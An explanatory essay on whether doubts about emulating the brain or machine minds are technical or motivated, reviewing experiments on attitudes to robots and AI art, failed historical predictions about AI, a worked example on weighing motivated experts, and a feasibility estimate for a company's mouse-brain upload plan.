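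The participants then considered three ways an employer might treat workers: replacing their meals with shakes, housing them in tiny capsule rooms and tracking their every movement with a wristband. Both groups mostly opposed these practices, but the people who had seen the dancing robot, and had seen more mind in it, opposed them slightly less. Their average support was 3.04, compared with 2.64 among the others. The researchers got a similar result with a smart mirror for home workouts, which they described either as sending encouraging messages or as measuring posture accurately.

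Kim and McGill explain this by *assimilation*. When a machine seems to have some of what makes us human, people see it as more like humans, and see humans as a little more like the machine. If that is right, the effect should reverse for a machine so unlike us that it serves as a contrast. In a second experiment, with 451 people, some participants also read a paragraph about the robot's infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and thermal vision. All participants then rated how far people in general lack human qualities, for instance by being superficial or "mechanical and cold".

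| Robot's abilities | After the dancing video | After the parkour video |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable to a human's | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Far beyond a human's | 2.83 | 3.16 |

Higher numbers mean that participants saw people as less human. As predicted, the dancing robot made participants see people as less human only when its abilities were ordinary.

Kim and McGill considered whether the participants were defending themselves against a threat, because people whose self-worth is under attack sometimes try to regain status at others' expense. In the first experiment, the dancing robot did not increase participants' desire for power. In the second, allowing for how threatening participants found the robot did not change the result. Kim and McGill also preregistered all their studies, recording their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

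The two lines of research do not directly contradict each other, since one measures which traits people consider essential to being human and the other measures how much of those traits they think people have. Someone could rate warmth as more essential than before and still find their colleagues cold. But a general drive to keep humans special ought to raise people's view of humans when a robot comes close to matching them, and in these experiments their view of humans fell.

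### Art with an AI label

In *Defending humankind* (2023), Millet, Buehler and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,708 people in which they showed groups the same picture and changed only what each group believed about its maker. Participants liked a work less, found it less creative and felt less awe if its label said that AI had made it. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

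*The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* (Malecki et al., 2025) lists nine studies, including the one by Millet and colleagues, in which people appreciated art less when they thought AI had made it. A later analysis by de Rooij found the same bias after combining 191 measurements from experiments published between 2017 and 2024. According to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, labelling a picture as AI-made affects even how people see its colour and brightness.

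Millet and colleagues interpret the bias as a defence of a worldview in which creativity belongs to humans. The difference between believers and others fits that interpretation, but simple deduction could also explain it. Anyone who already thinks only humans can be creative will conclude that a machine's painting is not creative, whether or not they want that to be true. In Kunda's experiment, the comparison with men helped separate motive from prior opinion. A comparable test here would have to vary how much people want humans to be unique without changing their opinions about creativity.

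People may also prefer human art for reasons unrelated to humanity's status. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* describes two of them. People take effort as a sign of quality, and they value an object more if they feel that something of its maker has passed into it by touch. The same reasons can lead someone to pay extra for a hand-knitted jumper without any wish to keep humans special.

Aversion to AI is modest on average, at least among consumers. *Not all AI is created equal (2025)* combined 440 measurements from 76,142 people and found an average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. It argues that this aversion depends heavily on context, is changing fast and often results from how researchers study it.

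The art experiments suggest that people judging a copy of a brain by what it says or makes may mark its answers down just because they know a machine produced them. It would therefore be wise not to tell judges which answers came from the machine.

### Robots that nobody could tell from people

Research on attitudes to today's robots has a weakness because these robots lack many human abilities. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine robots that have these abilities. In one experiment, one group saw a photograph of a woman who worked in a pharmacy and was told that she was human. A second group saw the same photograph but was told that she was an advanced robot, and a third saw a photograph of a real robot called Erica. Participants rated each from 0 to 10.

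| | Comfort shopping there | Has consciousness and a soul |
|---|---|---|
| Described as human | 9.11 | 8.60 |
| Same photograph, described as a robot | 5.35 | 1.68 |
| Actual robot | 3.92 | 0.90 |

In another experiment, people read that the robots would be "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way", and still rated them at 1.72 for qualities such as consciousness, empathy and a soul. People who saw the robot more as a living organism tended to give higher ratings. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people deny robots these qualities because robots are not biological, which they call a form of *speciesism*, preferential treatment for one's own species.

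That conclusion assumes that the robots deserve a higher rating. But Chalmers disagrees with Block and Seth about whether something could behave exactly like a human and feel nothing. A participant who answers "no consciousness" may be prejudiced, or may hold a rough version of biological naturalism. Including the soul in the measure makes it even harder to interpret, since many religious people think no manufactured thing could have one.

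In one of the later, more revealing experiments, 200 people watched a video of a professor arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. Participants then rated how strongly they believed that robots could eventually have such minds. The average was 6.36 after the first video and 3.02 after the second, although participants found the second speaker more convincing. Those who heard the case for robot minds felt more strongly that robots blurred the line between humans and machines, yet they were also more comfortable with a robot serving them in a shop. If the wish to keep humans special strongly shaped these people's beliefs, a short video should not have changed them so much. Some of the change may be compliance, though, because the researchers had asked participants to write down why the professor's arguments were likely to be true.

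The best evidence of a motive comes from a preregistered experiment about dangerous work. All 519 participants in the final sample read about robots that were physically and mentally indistinguishable from humans. One group also read that the robots were sent into radioactive mines, where they would die early. A comparison group read that the robots' parts would wear out naturally and the robots would eventually die. Participants answered on scales from 0 to 100.

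| What participants read | Robot understands harm | Moral concern for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 47.21 | 51.14 |
| Robots wear out and die | 48.58 | 49.49 |
| Robots die from work in radioactive mines | 40.05 | 35.32 |

De Freitas and colleagues compare this with how people think about meat. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people rated kangaroos as less able to suffer when the animals were labelled as food. Believing that the victim doesn't understand what is happening makes its treatment easier to accept.

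The drop of about seven points in understanding is small, and something other than self-interest could explain it. Anyone told that a robot was designed for radioactive mines might guess that its engineers had made it less sensitive, whatever the description said. A better test might keep the robot's job the same and vary only whether the participant benefits from it. Even so, this experiment comes closer than the others to showing that people reach a conclusion because it suits them.

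*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports five preregistered experiments, with 3,455 people in total, about future AI that looks, behaves and functions just like a human. On average, people rated even the most advanced systems about as conscious as an ant. Ratings rose when experts said the system was conscious, when it had a body, and when it was an exact digital copy of a human brain.

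The largest increase came when the AI had gradually developed from a human and kept that person's memories and character. This suggests that the intuition behind Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons one at a time appeals even to people who haven't read it. Or participants may have counted a former human as one of us, which would be group loyalty again. The averages also hide sharp disagreement about the more advanced systems, which many participants rated very low and others very high.

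### Motives for believing in machine minds

Anil Seth thinks a high opinion of humans can lead people to see minds in machines as well as to deny that machines have them. If we regard language as what makes us special, a machine that talks fluently will seem to have our other traits too, including consciousness. Few people wonder whether a program that predicts protein shapes has feelings, even though it may use much the same kind of artificial network as a chatbot.

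*Human exceptionalism*, the belief that humans are fundamentally unlike everything else, is a weak explanation for people's views because it can explain opposite ones. It can account for a person who says that no machine will ever think, and also for one who thinks that their chatbot is in love with them. To test it, researchers would have to predict which people would react in which way.

Some evidence suggests that conversation makes people more willing to see a mind in a machine. Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 Americans and found that those who used ChatGPT more were more likely to think it conscious, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI conscious most people say yes*. Its use of language may have persuaded them, or people who already sense a mind in ChatGPT may enjoy talking to it more.

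The headline of that report seems to clash with *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars (2025)*, in which 975 people rated 26 things and judged ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. But the two surveys asked different questions. Someone who thinks there is a slight chance that ChatGPT has some kind of awareness could contribute to the "yes" in the first and to the very low average in the second.

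Some people have personal reasons for wanting a machine to have a mind. In *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction* (2008), the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues found that lonelier people saw more of a mind in gadgets such as an alarm clock that runs away from its owner. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports that forming an emotional connection with the system also raised people's ratings of its consciousness. Each result identifies a reason for believing in a machine's mind that has little to do with how the machine works, though neither shows that the belief is wrong.

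Seth also mentions the hope of escaping death by uploading oneself. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies, with 952 participants, of who finds this attractive. Familiarity with science fiction strongly predicted approval. People who were anxious about death were also more accepting, while those who valued purity or were more easily disgusted by sexual matters tended to condemn the idea.

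The link between fear of death and views on uploading fits the idea that hope influences opinion. But participants judged whether uploading is acceptable, not whether it would work. A person could badly want to survive as an emulation and still think the chances are tiny, as may be true of many who pay to have their brains preserved.

Commercial interest is also a plausible motive, but it can favor either view. A company that sells artificial companions benefits if customers believe the companions care about them, while one that runs millions of copies of an AI as workers benefits if nobody thinks the copies can suffer. *What will society think about AI consciousness?* (Caviola, Sebo and Birch, 2025) draws on the history of attitudes to animals and includes economic factors among the likely influences on opinion. People dote on their dogs but eat pigs, and the experiment about radioactive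 mines suggests that they might be similarly inconsistent in how they treat robots.

Companies that make claims about emulation are mostly tempted to exaggerate. Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly, then explained two days later how much the upload left out. The company may have wanted to impress investors, or it may have been honestly enthusiastic at first and written more carefully later. Following Kunda's method, researchers could give the same evidence to people with and without shares in an emulation company, and ask them to judge two equally technical claims, only one of which affects the shares. If the shareholders were more generous than the others only towards that claim, greater expertise would be an unlikely explanation.

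### Volunteers and neuroscientists

None of these experiments shows why a neuroscientist doubts that a brain can be emulated. The participants were mostly members of online panels, and they rated how essential love is to humanity, how much they liked a picture, or how they would feel about a robot in a shop. Nobody asked them whether a point neuron captures enough of a real neuron, or whether an emulation must include nitric oxide.

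Expertise might weaken the influence of motives or strengthen it. Kunda argues that people can believe what they want only if they can find respectable reasons for it. Neuroscientists need better reasons than most people because their colleagues will check them, but they also know far more facts they can use to build a case. They may also have motives that a survey of the public would never detect, such as loyalty to the method they have spent their careers on. A scientist who has studied dendrites for thirty years may want dendrites to matter, regardless of the scientist's views on the place of humans in nature.

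Even for the volunteers, we can infer little about any one person from a difference between groups. In the first experiment by Xu and colleagues, the average ratings of people who read about capable robots and people who read nothing differed by 0.46 standard deviations. If the ratings in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, someone guessing a participant's group from their rating would be right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

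## How to tell a technical objection from a motivated one

Group averages cannot show why a particular person doubts that machines can copy the brain, so it is more useful to examine the doubt itself. In 1950, Alan Turing sorted the objections to thinking machines and included one he called "heads in the sand", which holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't. He thought that people seldom put it so openly but that it affects most of us, because we like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation. He suspected that it was especially strong among intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do, though he offered no evidence for this. He did not think the argument needed refuting and wrote that "consolation would be more appropriate."

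Turing expected supporters of the mathematical objection to accept the imitation game as a basis for discussion. In this game, a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought that people who dreaded the consequences of machines thinking, and people who believed that only humans have souls, would "probably not be interested in any criteria".

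### Four predictions about what machines would never do

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and not by chance. Language models now write competent sonnets, but people still dispute whether they feel anything, so that part of Jefferson's claim has not been refuted. Turing thought Jefferson would concede if a machine could defend its sonnet in conversation, for instance by explaining that "a spring day" would not scan in place of "a summer's day". Language models can do this too, but the argument about feeling continues, so Turing overestimated how far good answers would persuade people.

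Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first person to work full-time on machine translation, claimed in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work out what "pen" means in one short sentence. In his example, a boy looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." English speakers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen.

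He argued that a program could not reliably choose the right meaning of a word by looking at neighbouring words, as other researchers hoped. A program that took "pen" to mean a writing pen whenever "inkstand" appeared nearby would get "The pen was in the inkstand" right but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong. The program would need facts about the sizes of things and, more generally, a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". It would also have to draw inferences as people do, for example that a room with eight chairs has more than five.

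*Language models imply world models* (2026), a post on the blog The Universe of Discourse, describes a test of Bar-Hillel's sentence on Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude answered that "pen" most likely meant a playpen or animal pen, since a box would not fit inside a writing pen. It might have learned this from discussions of the example, so the blogger also asked, "what suit was the king?" Claude took this to be about playing cards. When the blogger asked about the king's colour instead, Claude suggested a chess piece. When told that the sentence came from German, it returned to cards, because German players call a suit a "colour". It was also too ready to accept that "suit" might be a misspelling of "soot". One informal conversation is weak evidence about translation in general, but a single program that can interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence is enough to refute the claim that no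 imaginable program could.

Bar-Hillel (1962) predicted that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of a qualified human translator's work, but today's language models do. In the same passage, he also mentions the view that the field was unlikely to escape its impasse without a radical change of approach. That view has proved more accurate, since the programs that eventually succeeded learned from enormous amounts of text instead of following handwritten rules.

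In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) predicted that digital computers would do well at rote tasks and simple formal ones, such as draughts. He thought they could manage chess, go and difficult mathematical proofs only to a small extent, and he called translation between natural languages and the recognition of varied, distorted patterns "totally intractable". He argued that people tolerate ambiguity, whereas a digital computer needs everything to be explicit from the start. A chess player, for example, makes the idea of "danger" only as precise as the position requires. He concluded that digital computers were near their limit, and that going further would take a different kind of machine, whose only existing prototype was the brain.

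Dreyfus was right about the state of the field. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat a program Simon had helped to write, and no computer beat the world champion until 1997. But the computer that did was digital, and so are the machines that now translate languages and recognise faces. Dreyfus had good reasons to think explicit rules would not be enough, but he mistakenly treated them as reasons to doubt digital hardware.

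Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, use the example "He saw her duck. She was afraid of the football hitting her." A program with handwritten rules might interpret "duck" as a bird, while one trained on large collections of text can use the word "football" to work out that the woman is lowering her head. They conclude that the success of language models calls Dreyfus's criticisms into question, at least if we judge by behaviour alone.

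The fourth prediction comes from Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He speculated that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Deep Blue could beat the world champion without being able to talk at all. The computer scientist Ernest Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the idea seemed far-fetched even in 1979.

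Hofstadter has since revised his broader view of AI. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 interview with Amy Jo Kim, he said he used to think anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, but now thought machines might soon eclipse us, perhaps in five years or perhaps in twenty. He said he hated this prospect, which terrified him and made him feel "diminished". He accepted the conclusion anyway when the evidence changed.

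This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that machines will never acquire some ability. It is a weaker reason to reject objections about how the brain works, because a machine can acquire an ability without copying the brain. Four famous predictions are also not a fair sample, and waiting can only prove a prediction of "never" wrong.

Optimists have a poor record with dates too. Simon's forecast was wrong, and so was Turing's 1950 prediction that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of the imitation game. No program could play that well in 2000.

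The failed predictions also don't show that the people who made them were defending human uniqueness. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the mathematician Seymour Papert accused Dreyfus of believing that no algorithm could do something because he could not imagine how one would. Bar-Hillel's word "imaginable" suggests that he made the same mistake. Turing gave a similar explanation for why people insist that a machine will never be kind, use words properly or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought that they had seen thousands of machines, all clumsy and built for one narrow purpose, and assumed that every possible machine must be like that.

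### A motive does not make an argument false

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. A mechanic who says that your brakes are worn will earn money if you believe it, but the brakes may still be worn. You can check by measuring the pads, and if they are two millimetres thick, they are worn regardless of what the mechanic earns.

Objections to thinking machines often come mixed with feelings about them. In a 2026 newspaper column, the journalist Sarah O'Connor says she worries that people will lose faith in who they are and become more like machines. She also reports that some scientists find the computer a poor metaphor for the brain, which the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa compares to a murmuration of starlings. A reader can share her worry and still examine Pessoa's comparison separately. It suggests that the brain's parts affect one another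 in complicated ways, which is true. But programmers have been simulating flocks of birds since the 1980s, so the comparison alone gives no reason why a machine could not simulate a brain. The argument would have the same weakness if it came from someone who wanted thinking machines to exist.

The fallacy can also work in a claim's favour. Hofstadter hates the idea that machines will overtake us, which makes him seem honest when he estimates that it will take five to twenty years, but he could still be wrong.

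Motives matter least when anyone can check the evidence. The mathematician who announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture works for Anthropic, which benefits when its language model does something impressive. That is no reason to doubt the result, because a short calculation confirms it. But outsiders cannot repeat the reasoning behind an expert's estimate that there is a 40% chance of emulating a brain, so they have to decide how far to trust the expert.

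An argument may be one-sided even if anyone can check it. A scientist could report ten accurate findings about how complicated neurons are and leave out five about how well simple models predict their behavior. Ziva Kunda's work suggests that people do this without noticing. If you suspect a motive, the sensible response is to look for the evidence the person left out.

### How much weight to give an expert's word

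Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a certain technical objection is correct, and you cannot judge it yourself. Then an expert who endorses 80% of true objections and 20% of false ones endorses it. These numbers are invented to show how the reasoning works.

On your estimate, 30 of every 100 objections like this one are true and 70 are false. The expert endorses 80% of the true ones (24) and 20% of the false ones (14), or 38 in all. The chance that an endorsed objection is true is therefore 24/38, or about 63%.

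If the expert badly wants machines to fail, and therefore endorses 60% of false objections instead of 20%, they endorse 42 false objections alongside the same 24 true ones. The chance that an endorsed objection is true then falls to 24/66, or 36%. The table also includes an expert who wants the objection to be false and is reluctant to endorse any like it.

| Expert | True objections endorsed (of 30) | False objections endorsed (of 70) | Chance that an endorsed objection is true |
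|---|---|---|---|
| No motive | 24 | 14 | 63% |
| Wants the objection to be true | 24 | 42 | 36% |
| Wants the objection to be false | 18 | 7 | 72% |

The motivated expert's endorsement is still some evidence for the objection, because it raises your estimate from 30% to 36%. If the expert endorsed every objection, true or false, the endorsement wouldn't be evidence and you would stay at 30%. You should go below 30% only if the expert endorses false objections more often than true ones, and wishful thinking alone gives no reason to expect that. So discovering a motive may remove the support that someone's word gave to a claim, but it is not evidence against the claim.

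Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence if they share a motive. If two experts with no motive reached the same view independently, the second would raise your belief from 63% to 87%. If both had the same strong motive, the second would raise it only from 36% to 43%, and by even less if they had persuaded each other.

It is hard to know which row of the table applies. Nobody has measured how much a wish to keep humans special affects neuroscientists' judgement, or how much owning shares in an AI company affects engineers' judgement. Each side can easily assume that the other belongs in the second row.

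### Five questions for any objection

Checking how well an objection holds up and how its supporters treat evidence is usually easier than discovering their motives. The five questions below are an original synthesis, not an established test. They draw on the classification by Campero and colleagues, Turing's remark about criteria and Kunda's experiments.

1. Which mechanism does the objection concern, at which level, and how much would it rule out if it were correct?
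2. What result would defeat it?
3. Would it also rule out copying a mouse's brain, and would it imply that the human brain itself cannot do what it does?
4. Has it changed as machines improved?
5. Would the person who holds it accept equally weak evidence for the opposite view?

The first two questions help decide whether an objection is technical. Bar-Hillel's objection passes both. He named a task and the knowledge a machine would need for it, so others could find out that he was wrong. An objection that no result could refute may still be true, but engineering cannot settle whether it is.

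Applying an objection to brains can expose a flaw in it and give a clue to the motive behind it. If the objection implies that the human brain cannot think, something must be wrong with it, because the human brain does think. "Mere chemistry cannot understand anything" fails for this reason, unless the speaker believes that something besides the brain does the understanding. The clue to motive is whether the objection also rules out replicating a mouse's brain. If it does, people who want to keep humans special gain little from it, since it would set all animals apart from machines.

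A change of position can be honest. Many people thought that chess required general intelligence, learned from Deep Blue that it does not, and said so. A change is more suspicious when someone names an ability as the mark of real thought, drops it when a machine acquires it, and names another without admitting that the first claim was wrong. One way to guard against this is to write down, before the next advance, what would change your mind.

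You can answer the last question about yourself by imagining the same study with the opposite result. If you would then object to its small sample, the objection applies now too. The answers to this question and the one about shifting claims are evidence about a person's fairness, which matters only to the extent that you rely on that person's word.

### Five objections put to the test

The table gives short answers to the first two questions, and to the part about mice, for five objections.

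| Objection | What it concerns | What it would rule out | What would defeat it | Does it apply to mice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's theorem | Mathematical ability | A complete copy of a mathematician's mind on any computer | Showing that mathematicians cannot be sure their own reasoning is consistent | No |
| Nitric oxide | How neurons physically respond to a gas | A practical replacement for neurons, and perhaps a practical emulation | Finding that a coarse map of the gas predicts neurons' activity as well as a fine one | Yes |
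| Microtubules | Consciousness and a non-computable physical process | An equivalent on any ordinary computer | Finding that microtubules in living neurons lose coherence too quickly | Yes |
| "It is only pattern matching" | A procedure, usually not specified | Unclear | Nothing, until somebody names a task | Unclear |
| Humans bear God's image | What a human being is | A machine that is truly human | No experiment | No |

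Lucas uses Gödel's theorem to argue that, for any consistent machine, a mathematician can recognize as true a statement the machine cannot prove. Mice do not prove theorems, so the argument does not rule out a perfect emulation of a mouse. That makes it attractive to anyone who wants to keep humans special, but its weakness is separate from that appeal. If the brain's activity is computable, the theorem applies to mathematicians too, and they cannot do what Lucas says they can.

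Lucas's argument has not changed as machines improved, but it does not hold humans and machines to the same standard. Lucas demands that a machine prove its own consistency, but he assumes his own. His objection is technical but has an unsupported premise, and we can see that without knowing anything about his hopes.

Rosa Cao's objection about nitric oxide applies to mice as much as to people, so it would be an odd choice for someone trying to defend human uniqueness. It does not imply that the human brain cannot work, since living neurons already respond to the gas. Cao also allows that machines may reproduce specific abilities under restricted conditions, and people who only want reasons to say no rarely limit their objections in this way.

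Her argument dates from 2022, so it is too early to tell whether she would shift it. The fly model predicted the results of many experiments even though it included almost no neuromodulation, which makes it a fair test of equal standards. Anyone who counts the gas's known effects on neurons as evidence that it matters should also count the fly model as evidence that some circuits can do without such detail. Of the five objections, this one most clearly depends on a measurement that nobody has made.

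The microtubule objection does not set humans apart, because tubulin, the protein that forms microtubules, is found in animals and plants, and in the liver as well as the brain. Supporters of the objection therefore have to explain why liver cells are not conscious. They have revised their theory in response to physicists rather than to better machines, and now allow much faster quantum collapses than they once proposed.

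The experiment in which a drug delayed unconsciousness in eight rats is a good test of whether people apply the same standard to results they like and results they don't. Supporters of the theory who would have blamed the small sample if the drug had caused no delay should not make much of the positive result. Likewise, critics who would have welcomed a negative result from eight rats should not dismiss this one because the sample was small.

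**"It is only pattern matching."** The word "only" implies that the brain does something more. But neurons also respond to patterns in their inputs, so the objection applies equally to the human brain until somebody specifies what else the brain does. Turing noticed in 1950 that explaining how a machine might do something rarely impresses people, because they think any mechanical method is "really rather base". If people dismiss every method once they understand it, no machine can meet their standard.

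Campero and colleagues discuss researchers such as Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who argue that current algorithms lack something essential for general intelligence or understanding. Someone who makes this argument and expects every future digital approach to have similar limits is raising a practical difficulty for digital machines. But if they think a different kind of program would succeed, they are making a suggestion to engineers, not objecting to machines.

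Hofstadter offers a usable criterion for whether a program's words mean anything. In the 1960s he wrote a program that produced grammatical sentences by choosing words at random. He decided that its words meant nothing because they did not track anything in the world. On his view, symbols have meaning when they correspond to things consistently over a long time, and he thinks the symbols in recent language models do so to a great extent. A critic could dispute the criterion or the evidence, and either way the two would have something to investigate.

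Equal standards matter because striking examples are easy to find. Hofstadter mentions a supposed proof by ChatGPT that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, although n = 1 gives 4. One such blunder doesn't show that a machine understands nothing, just as it wouldn't for a student. Nor does one brilliant answer show that the machine understands everything, since people can guess well once without being geniuses. Critics and enthusiasts both need results from many problems, chosen before anyone has seen the answers.

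In Crossway's *Why Computers Can Never Replace the Human Brain*, the philosopher Bradley Sickler writes that humans are a unity of spirit and matter and bear the image of God. He therefore doubts that any machinery could produce a mind like ours, and says that even a machine that behaved exactly like a person would not convince him. He presents this openly as a belief about human nature and acknowledges that the article is too short to defend it. His objection therefore rests on a stated premise that readers can reject, not on a disguised motive.

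Turing linked the popularity of the theological argument to the wish to feel superior. That may be true of some people, but others accept the argument because of their upbringing, their reading of scripture or philosophical arguments against materialism. Sickler also gives an unusual answer to the question about the human brain. He agrees that the brain alone could not produce a conscious person, because he thinks people also have a spirit. That answer is consistent with his belief, so it isn't a sign of a bad argument.

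The premise alone does not lead to his conclusion. Turing replied in theological terms that an all-powerful God could give a soul to an elephant, and asked why the same would not hold for a machine. He thought building such a machine would be no more irreverent than having children, since in both cases people provide a home for a soul that God creates. A believer who says that no machine could have a soul needs a further reason to think that God would not give it one. The premise is also compatible with cochlear implants, artificial memories and even an emulation that behaves like a person, as long as nobody calls the emulation human.

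Sickler also raises separate technical doubts, which we can judge like any others. He says that mapping a brain in enough detail is practically impossible, and perhaps impossible in theory, and that even a perfect map would not explain why brains are conscious. The practical difficulty is real at present, and many people who are not religious share his doubt about explaining consciousness. He also says that no existing technology has done well at generalizing to unfamiliar situations. Machines have since improved a great deal at this, so that claim now needs revising, but giving it up would not change what he believes about the soul.

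### A claim that uploading is near

Enthusiasts should face the same questions. Eon Systems, the company that announced an "uploaded" fruit fly, plans to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years.

Eon's target is clear only if the company says what it means by an emulation. The criteria of Zanichelli and colleagues require an accurate map of nearly all the neurons, among other things. If Eon commits to a standard like that, its claim can be checked at the deadline, but if it promises only a virtual mouse that behaves realistically, almost nothing could count as failure.

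An argument that a machine has replicated a brain proves too much if the same evidence would also support something absurd. For example, a virtual fly's realistic walk is not enough to show that a fly's brain has been replicated, because a virtual fly can also walk convincingly with a worm's connectome for a brain.

Under criticism, Eon also went from claiming an "uploaded" fly to describing different levels of uploading. This may be honest clarification, but if "uploading" can mean any level, the company could announce an uploaded mouse no matter what it builds. Eon also treated the fly's walking, grooming and eating as evidence of an upload, so by the same standard it should treat the fly's lack of hunger and learning as evidence against one.

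Eon has a commercial interest in sounding confident, so its word should not count for much. If a company would announce the same plan whether or not it was feasible, the announcement is not evidence of feasibility. But Eon's interest does not make the plan impossible, and a rough calculation of whether it could work is more useful than speculation about the founders' motives.

A mouse has about 70 million neurons. If people spent 19 minutes checking each one, as they did for the first complete map of a fly's brain, the work would take 22 million hours, or about 11,000 working years. Finishing in two years would require about 5,500 people, but fewer than 500 people worldwide now work directly on brain emulation. Even if software cut the work tenfold, it would still require 550 people, not counting the work of recording the neurons' activity and building the model. To meet its deadline, Eon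 would need a much larger workforce or far better automation. AI is improving fast enough that such automation is possible, but the deadline wouldn't deserve much confidence until Eon had demonstrated it on a substantial piece of mouse brain.
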